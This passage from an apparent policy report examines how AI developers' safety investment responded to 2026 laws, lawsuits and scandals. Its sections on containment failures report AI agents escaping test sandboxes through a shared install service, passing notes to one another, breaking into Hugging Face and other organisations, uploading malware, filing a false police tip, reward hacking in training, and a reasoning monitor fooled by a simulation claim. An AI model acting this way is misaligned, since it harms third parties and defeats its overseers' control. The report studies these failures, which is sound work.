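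Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and correct their mistakes. Their work also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release, so the time a developer gives outside testers is one of the clearer signs of safety investment. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological dangers, companies would state roughly how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. If companies published that figure for every model, outsiders could use it to check a claim like the Financial Times', which relied on eight anonymous sources.

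### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) sets out the law's main duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report by the time they release it. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and review it every year. In the framework, they must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and govern internal use of their models. They must also include in their release reports a summary of the risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, information that Google withheld in April 2025.

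Companies choose what goes into their frameworks but must then follow them, and the law forbids misleading statements about compliance. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law doesn't make developers liable for the harm their models cause. General consumer law, such as the ban on false advertising, still applies to what companies publish, they add.

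New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce those rules until a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model when they put it on the market. The public may see much less, so the law could lead developers to test more without visibly disclosing more.

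| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who reads the release report | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on the severity |
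| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer with a duty to publish a framework. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk 0.005% of it per violation in California and up to 3%, or $600 million, in Europe. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a penalty had to reach 30% of the value of winning before five competing teams became moderately careful, and even the European maximum is probably far below that. Besides the legal penalty, a finding that a company broke a safety law would damage its reputation.

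SB 53 also replaces the companies' own labels with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't exempt a model by saying that another of its models is better. But outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much computing power they use for training. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that California has no register of the developers its law covers, while New York will have one.

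### Frameworks written for regulators

Some companies wrote new documents just as the legal deadlines arrived. Zhu found that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, and July 2026, the month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. One passage on revisions follows the wording of the California statute almost exactly. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it introduced as explaining how its practices match California's law and the European Code. The timing and wording leave little doubt that the laws caused these documents.

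Both companies also kept their older, voluntary frameworks. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, with some practices that go beyond what the law requires. Legal caution is one likely reason for having two documents. If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company has an incentive to include only what it must in the document the regulator will read.

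The legally required document can be harder for the public to check than the voluntary one. Since version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each revision, so readers can see every change. For its compliance framework, it publishes a list of changes but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the list against them.

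California's SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong remedy because a company can justify its changes without listing them. Across the frameworks he studied, companies' accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Many of these revisions predate SB 53, so the figures reflect an existing habit that the law has to change rather than a failure of the law.

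### Reports in 2026

Critics of OpenAI's 2026 releases have complained about what its safety reports omit, whereas in 2025 they complained mainly that the reports were late or missing. This improvement began before SB 53 took effect. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 and xAI released Grok 4.1, both with safety documentation from the start. Google's was fuller than the six pages it had first published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *AI Transparency Atlas* describes its sections on safety evaluations and frontier safety as detailed.

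By then SB 53 had been law for seven weeks, the European duties had applied for three months, and the two companies had faced months of criticism. Any combination of the three could have motivated them. The European duties are the least convincing explanation for the public documents, because those duties mostly concern what a company sends to the AI Office.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high". The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this was a misreading, but conceded that the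 framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

OpenAI had clarified the rule this way in the safety report released with the model, where it also applied the rule to that model. The clarification may have been an honest attempt to fix bad drafting, but it shows how much freedom a company has when it writes the standard that the state enforces. No penalty or ruling over the complaint has become public.

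In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation against OpenAI. In its new framework, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

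Ratings are missing in four categories for each of three models, 12 in total. If a court counted each missing rating as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty every time, OpenAI would owe $12 million.

A missing rating doesn't always mean that the developer skipped the test. OpenAI had assessed the same models under its Preparedness Framework and published that framework's highest cyber risk rating, "critical", for GPT-6 Astra. The missing rating for loss of control is more worrying because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI tested for it and left the results out or never made the assessment it had promised.

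### More publication, but not clearly more testing

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect how companies manage risk. Ten months later, there is clear evidence of an effect on paperwork, as companies have published documents they wouldn't otherwise have written. Critics can also now accuse companies of breaking a law instead of a promise.

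There is no evidence that developers now test more. Nobody has published figures for 2026 that would show whether testers get more time than they did in 2025. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum amount of testing, and a developer that makes little use of outside evaluators can comply by describing that use accurately.

Complete documentation is a poor substitute for such figures. In late 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* scored how fully companies documented their models, and xAI was among the best, at about 80%. At almost the same time, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety practices.

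Still, the law could change testing in two ways. First, it makes a company's promises to act enforceable, as well as its promises to publish. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint was about safeguards that OpenAI had allegedly skipped, and a ruling against OpenAI would have given every developer a reason to put safeguards in place before a release. Second, SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. Outsiders rarely learn that a company has skipped a test unless an employee tells them, so this protection may matter more than the reports.

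However, enforcing rules that companies write themselves rewards them for writing weak ones, since a company that promises little has few promises to break. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune. Regulators would have to counter this by demanding more detail. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims, and lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Kwon and Casper are less hopeful about the checking, pointing out that SB 53 gives officials summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data and provides no independent way to verify them.

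The European Code is more likely to affect testing directly, because signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. But the Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest three levels of access, ranging from only sending the model questions and reading its answers to examining its inner workings and retraining it. If the AI Office accepted the lowest level for every model, companies could comply without changing much.

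### Models used only inside the company

A duty to report at release does not cover models that a company never releases, or the months when it uses a model internally before release. Kwon and Casper argue that this gap is serious because internal models often have fewer safeguards and more power than the public versions. Staff may use a version that obeys any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs.

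California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, and New York's law has a similar rule. But the California Legislature made these summaries confidential and exempted them from public-records requests. Kwon and Casper add that both laws leave important terms undefined, such as how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before some duties apply. A model that changes every week can also be quite different by the time the next summary is due.

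In their separate paper on internal use, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who oversees them. They would put some of this in public safety reports and the rest in confidential reports to regulators, because details of security measures could help an attacker.

These rules had an early test in the summer of 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California said this incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its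 developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI anyway. He had announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). He opened a formal investigation in August 2026, served a subpoena in late September and sued in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair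 competition and public nuisance.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments. If he wins, a company's voluntary statements about safety could expose it to penalties even where SB 53 doesn't apply. That would give developers a reason to test as carefully as they say they do, but also a reason to say less about safety.

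The complaint also suggests that outsiders learn little about internal testing. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during tests, but refused to give details of all the incidents. He says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

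In Europe, the Commission began using its new powers within about ten weeks of gaining them. On October 9 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lists the topics as security (including whether models can escape their test environments), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models. These questions concern safety work itself, not just what companies publish about it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

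On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Commission may not have the power to go much further. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the summer's incidents because both companies were testing models at the time. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a company could be fined 3% of its turnover for mishandling the risks of a model it sells, but could not be fined under the Act for letting a more dangerous model escape during a test.

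## How companies changed after public failures

A company can react to a public failure within days, long before a new law takes effect. These cases have no comparison group, so the main evidence about cause is the order of events. If a company acts after a reporter's question but before any regulator or court gets involved, press attention is the most likely cause. But the company also learns about its own product from the failure, and it might have made the same fix even if nobody outside had heard of the problem.

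### Chatbots and young users

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters had obtained the document, which was more than 200 pages long, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Meta had deleted the passages on romance with children earlier that month, after Reuters asked about them. The public did not yet know about the guidelines, so the deletion is good evidence that a reporter's questions can get a company to act. But deleting passages takes little effort, and Meta conceded that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

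On August 29 Meta took a more expensive step, saying it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and not to have romantic conversations with them. By then a US senator had opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies, so the press was no longer the only source of pressure. In January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. A trial over child safety on its platforms was due to start in New Mexico within days, so litigation is a plausible reason for the timing.

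The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users registered as minors. Meta responded by blocking this in its main chatbot for those accounts, but it did not correct the underlying rule. The guidelines that Reuters obtained still permitted romantic talk with children that summer.

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In a post the same day, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls. Companies rarely admit that outside events changed the timing of a disclosure, but OpenAI said it had planned to publish later and that recent cases had persuaded it to share more now.

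OpenAI promised on September 2 to release the parental controls within a month, and it released them on September 29. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, didn't order OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots and children until September 11, so the order can't have prompted the promise. The lawsuit and the heavy press coverage of it began on the same day, so their effects can't be separated by date.

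OpenAI announced a second measure, age prediction, on September 16, hours before Raine's father testified to a Senate committee. The software estimates from a person's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18, and applies stricter rules if they probably are. It began to reach users in January 2026, just after a California law on companion chatbots took effect. The lawsuit, the press, senators and regulators could all have influenced OpenAI.

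In October 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had bypassed the parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age prediction could partly fix this because it doesn't rely on the user's stated age, but it also makes mistakes.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, took much longer to make its largest change. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Within about a day, the company announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. That December, three days after a second lawsuit, it announced a more restricted model for teenagers.

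The restricted model didn't solve the problem. In 2025 researchers for two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to the company's chatbots through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups were campaigning against the company and chose which characters to test, so the rate may be higher than what an ordinary teenager would experience.

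On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, citing news reports and questions from regulators. California's governor had signed the companion chatbot law two weeks earlier, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The first lawsuit against the company had been running for a year without prompting so drastic a change, which suggests that the threat of regulation made the difference. But the lawsuit had also become a greater threat in May, when a judge refused to dismiss it. Either way, the change was a real safety investment, because the company gave up users.

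### OpenAI's models escape from a test

The containment failures of 2026 are much better documented than the cases involving young users because OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed timelines. OpenAI was testing models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Each agent was supposed to work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no open route to the internet. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents found they could use it to leave notes for one another and reach the internet.

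In July, agents working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym searched for the answers online. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and later announcements.

| Dates in 2026 | What had happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 to July 4 | Agents reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this, and staff traced an alert on June 27 to the test | Let the test continue |
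| July 5 to 7 | Agents had taken control of the shared service and caused an outage | Closed the flaws it knew about and restarted testing |
| July 16 to 21 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents. OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert on July 19 | Stopped the test, cut network access and said publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 22 to August 18 | Outsiders demanded details. OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks | Shut down the research model, paused some training for two weeks and expanded monitoring |
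| September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

OpenAI reacted far more strongly to similar warnings after the incident became public. In June, the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, even though they knew agents were using the shared service to communicate and move around the network. In September, OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days after a research model got limited internet access.

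Publicity can't fully explain the change. An OpenAI alert prompted the first shutdown before anyone outside the company knew that its models were responsible. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which would have alarmed any company. Still, OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role for long. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already told the public that AI agents were behind the attack, and Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's shared service during its investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police.

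The two-week pause has another possible explanation. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down that month even without a scandal, to keep a voluntary commitment.

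OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it added the new safeguards. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said the company was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. The second account fits the dates better, because OpenAI shut down the research model in July, before it had announced any concern about Astra, and then imposed its strictest rules on Astra.

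These measures were expensive. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. It also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a test running agents on 100 chips would need roughly 20 more to check what the agents are doing. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

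OpenAI also disclosed more. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted details of the attack, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report, which included the warnings it had missed, on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behavior the same day. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters were still undisclosed.

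The evidence that the repairs work comes mostly from OpenAI. It ran its current monitoring on records of the incident and found that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so it should do well on that incident. The September failure was a more realistic test of the August controls, which didn't keep every model off the internet.

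During the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for a stricter approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the evidence that a major training run is safe before continuing it. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its strongest models also continually tried to find weaknesses in the containment. Removing internet access is a more thorough fix than monitoring it for misuse, and OpenAI did so only after a second failure.

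A measure announced after an incident may have been planned before it. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face said anything. The attack strengthened the case for the bill and drew attention to it, but the bill was already written. Some of the companies' repairs may also have begun before the failures became public.

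### Anthropic checks its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began its own search because of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI named its models on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and started to review 141,006 past test runs. By July 24 it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and it told the public on July 30.

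An outside partner had built the environment for the tests, and a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. The two organizations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the intrusions might have gone undiscovered for months. Similarly, Johnson found that workplaces became safer after OSHA publicized a fine against a nearby workplace. Anthropic may have feared a similar scandal or realized that its tests could have the same technical weakness, but either way it acted because another company's failure had become public.

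Preparing for an outside investigator led Anthropic to discover a failure that its own review had overlooked. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company noticed a group of test runs that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic had invested heavily in safety before any of this came out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier measures:

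- In February it discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to get rewards without doing its tasks properly.
- In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of them for repair.
- From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

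These decisions took staff time and delayed products, and no scandal had forced them, so they are evidence that internal motives can produce safety investment. This evidence is limited because Anthropic described the work only after its incidents had become public, when it had good reason to look careful. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for some of the work, such as protecting its models from theft. By its own account, the effort overlooked the tests where the failures happened, especially those run by outside partners.

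After the disclosure, Anthropic installed software that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test before they can run. It moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and asked every outside tester using models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Anthropic had told Axios that its guardrails prevented the behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 19, 2026). Anthropic's own pause in training was narrower than OpenAI's, but it fits awkwardly with that statement.

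In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because the prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access. It also withdrew that explanation in September. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to a public site despite considerable evidence that the site was real, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on. METR got access to staff and records for an independent inquiry.

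Anthropic tested some of its changes, with mixed results. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But biased reasoning had been declining across successive Claude models, so the improvement may have had little to do with the incidents. The software that blocks escapes reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was a simulation.

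The August measures still allowed live internet access in some tests. On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company planned better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behavior. In July one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

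Meta and Google also confirmed that summer that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The confirmations show that the weakness was common across the industry, but not what either company did to prevent another failure.

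### Grok's repeated failures

xAI's chatbot Grok is the clearest example of an exposure that led to no lasting improvement. On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, and users of the social network X quickly noticed. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to publish the prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

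On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI removed posts and took out an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours. The cause differed from the one in May, but round-the-clock monitoring and a proper review of changes should have caught both. Grok's sexualised images of real people caused another scandal around the end of the year.

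xAI's promise to publish its prompts did have an effect, because outsiders could then see the instruction on politically incorrect claims and watch the company delete it. Disclosure improved after the first scandal, but the safeguards were still too weak to prevent the second.

It is hard to tell from outside whether xAI did nothing in between or made fixes that failed. It may have hired monitors who were too few or too slow, or reviewed the July change and approved it.

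### The bias in famous cases

The companies in these cases all faced unusually heavy attention, so the cases are a poor sample of how companies respond to criticism. Suppose outsiders expose 100 faults in a year. Ten become famous, and companies repair eight. The other 90 get little attention, and companies repair 18. Someone who studied only the famous cases would find a repair rate of 80%, but the rate for all 100 is 26%.

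A company's response can also make a case famous. OpenAI's pause was news partly because, as Forlini notes, the company had never paused development over safety. A company that ignores the same complaint gives reporters less to write about, so researchers are less likely to hear of the case.

Famous cases can also exaggerate the role of scandal because they leave out problems that companies fix before anyone complains. Anthropic's decision to discard training in February would have stayed unknown if the company hadn't described it six months later. If most safety work happens this way, scandals explain only a small part of it.

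Scandals tend to follow unusually bad moments. A company that has just had its worst month will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. Researchers could estimate how much of the improvement would have happened anyway if they had dozens of similar incidents, but they can't with only one or two per company.

A fairer study would list every fault that outsiders reported in a given period before checking what happened to any of them. Researchers could then record whether the company replied, what it changed and whether the fault was still there six months later. They would also need to count faults that outsiders reported privately, since a company that repairs those quickly may never have a scandal.

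### Fast repairs and lasting ones

The table counts days from the date each matter became public. The count starts with Hugging Face's announcement for OpenAI's models and with OpenAI's disclosure for Anthropic's models.

| Case | First change | Larger change | Later evidence of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules for minors | Before publication | Retraining announced after 15 days; teenagers' loss of AI characters after 162 | An earlier exposure had not changed the rules |
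| ChatGPT and the Raine lawsuit | Promise on the same day | Parental controls after 34 days; age prediction after 147 | A columnist got around the controls in minutes |
| Character.AI | About 1 day | End of open-ended chat for minors announced after 372 days | Testers found frequent harm before the ban |
| Grok's prompts | 1 day | None that held | New failure after 55 days |
| OpenAI's containment | 4 days | Training pause announced after 33 days | A model reached the internet again in September |
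| Anthropic's containment | 2 days | Live internet suspended in internal tests after 80 days | More unintended actions reported in October |

Companies acted within days when they could delete a rule, edit a prompt or stop a test. Product features such as parental controls took weeks. Changes took longer when they needed new technology, as age prediction did, or meant giving up something valuable, such as teenage customers or realistic tests with internet access. Changing how a model behaves takes even longer, and Anthropic's newer models had improved but were still not reliable.

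Quick repairs often left the weakness in place. Character.AI tried pop-ups and a restricted model before it ended open-ended chat for minors, and Anthropic tried better monitoring before it cut off live internet access in its internal tests. Both companies gave up the risky activity only after more failures or more pressure. Ending an activity should be a more lasting repair than trying to make it safer, since it doesn't depend on a filter working every time or on an employee reading an alert correctly. But a company can reverse that decision by restoring the feature or the internet access, so the repair lasts only as long as the company is willing to accept the drawbacks.

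In October 2025, 49 days after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax restrictions for adults that it had placed on ChatGPT because of mental health concerns. Protections for teenagers stayed in place. Altman said new tools made the change safe. He may have been right, but outsiders had no before-and-after test to check his claim.

The containment controls have lasted so far. OpenAI was still tightening its own four months after the attack, and in November Anthropic delayed its next training run, though it said no incident had prompted the delay. But both companies are still under scrutiny. California is suing OpenAI, and the European Commission is preparing to investigate both, so neither has yet had a chance to relax its controls unobserved.

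## Whether customers and investors reward safety

A developer can more easily keep a costly safeguard if customers or investors reward it. In economic models of reputation, exposing a careless company changes its behavior only if customers or investors then leave. Surveys, app data, payment records and share prices give some idea of whether they do.

### What business customers worry about

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from the Stanford University AI institute HAI, includes a McKinsey survey of business leaders in several regions, though not China. Respondents reported which AI risks they considered relevant in 2025 and which they were actively reducing.

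| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Breaking regulations | 63% | 53% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Damage to the organization's reputation | 37% | 29% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

The risks at the top of the table cost the buyer money, while those at the bottom mostly harm other people. A firm that uses a model to summarize invoices suffers if the model gets the totals wrong or leaks them, but it loses nothing if the model helps a stranger make a weapon. Concern about inaccuracy rose by 14 percentage points in a year, while concern about national security rose by one point.

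Executives who gave these answers may still care about disasters. A bank that uses AI to draft emails can reasonably say that physical safety isn't relevant. But a danger that buyers consider irrelevant to their own use of AI is unlikely to affect which model they choose.

Other surveys also put errors and leaks near the top of companies' concerns about AI. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from the analyst firm Futurum, reports a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026. In it, 55% of organizations named reliability and made-up answers as a top challenge with generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. When Futurum asked how companies choose AI suppliers, expertise came first, data handling and privacy second at 51%, and price third at 45%. The firms behind these surveys sell research and advice about AI, so they have a stake in the answers, though a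 smaller one than a developer has.

Buyers therefore use "safety" mostly to mean accuracy and security. Work on these counts as safety investment, and some of it also protects third parties. In the McKinsey survey, 62% named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using AI agents at full scale. A developer that can keep its agents within their permitted limits has a selling point with those companies, and the same controls would make it harder for an agent to break into someone else's systems.

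### Trials, questionnaires and insurance

Even buyers who care about safety may be unable to judge it. In a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in March, a third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Many companies rely on trials instead, and according to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, more than 60% of business buyers pay for some kind of trial. A trial of a few weeks will probably show whether a chatbot invents figures, but not whether its developer skipped a test for biological risks.

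Forrester found that groups buying products with generative AI had 14 members on average, compared with seven for other purchases. It also found that procurement staff were decision-makers in 53% of business purchases overall. Buyers can send suppliers a questionnaire based on a published standard. In the McKinsey survey, 36% of organizations said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, influenced their decisions about responsible AI.

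A buyer's questionnaire mainly rewards disclosure, which fits the finding that developers selling to businesses published more than others in 2025. It also rewards testing only if the buyer checks the answers. Companies rarely publish which suppliers they rejected and why, so outsiders can't tell how often developers have lost sales because of poor answers.

Insurers could reward safety more directly by charging less to companies that use safer models, but so far many have moved toward excluding AI altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office, whose forms much of the industry uses. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data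 and can create content. The exclusion therefore applies regardless of how carefully a model was tested.

S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, applies even if a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

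It isn't clear how many policies now contain such clauses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption. But in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin and someone who helped write the standard clauses both said they didn't yet know how many insurers would use them. McMullin thought some insurers might not use them because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, or might cover AI for an extra premium.

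Insurers would do more for safety by charging extra to cover AI risks than by excluding them, because an insurer that pays claims has a reason to find out which models cause fewer of them. But it would learn mostly about ordinary business losses. In a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal, patent, copyright and privacy-type claims each made up 10 to 12% of AI lawsuits. Exclusions could also help indirectly, since a company without cover should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

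### Whether a safety reputation wins business

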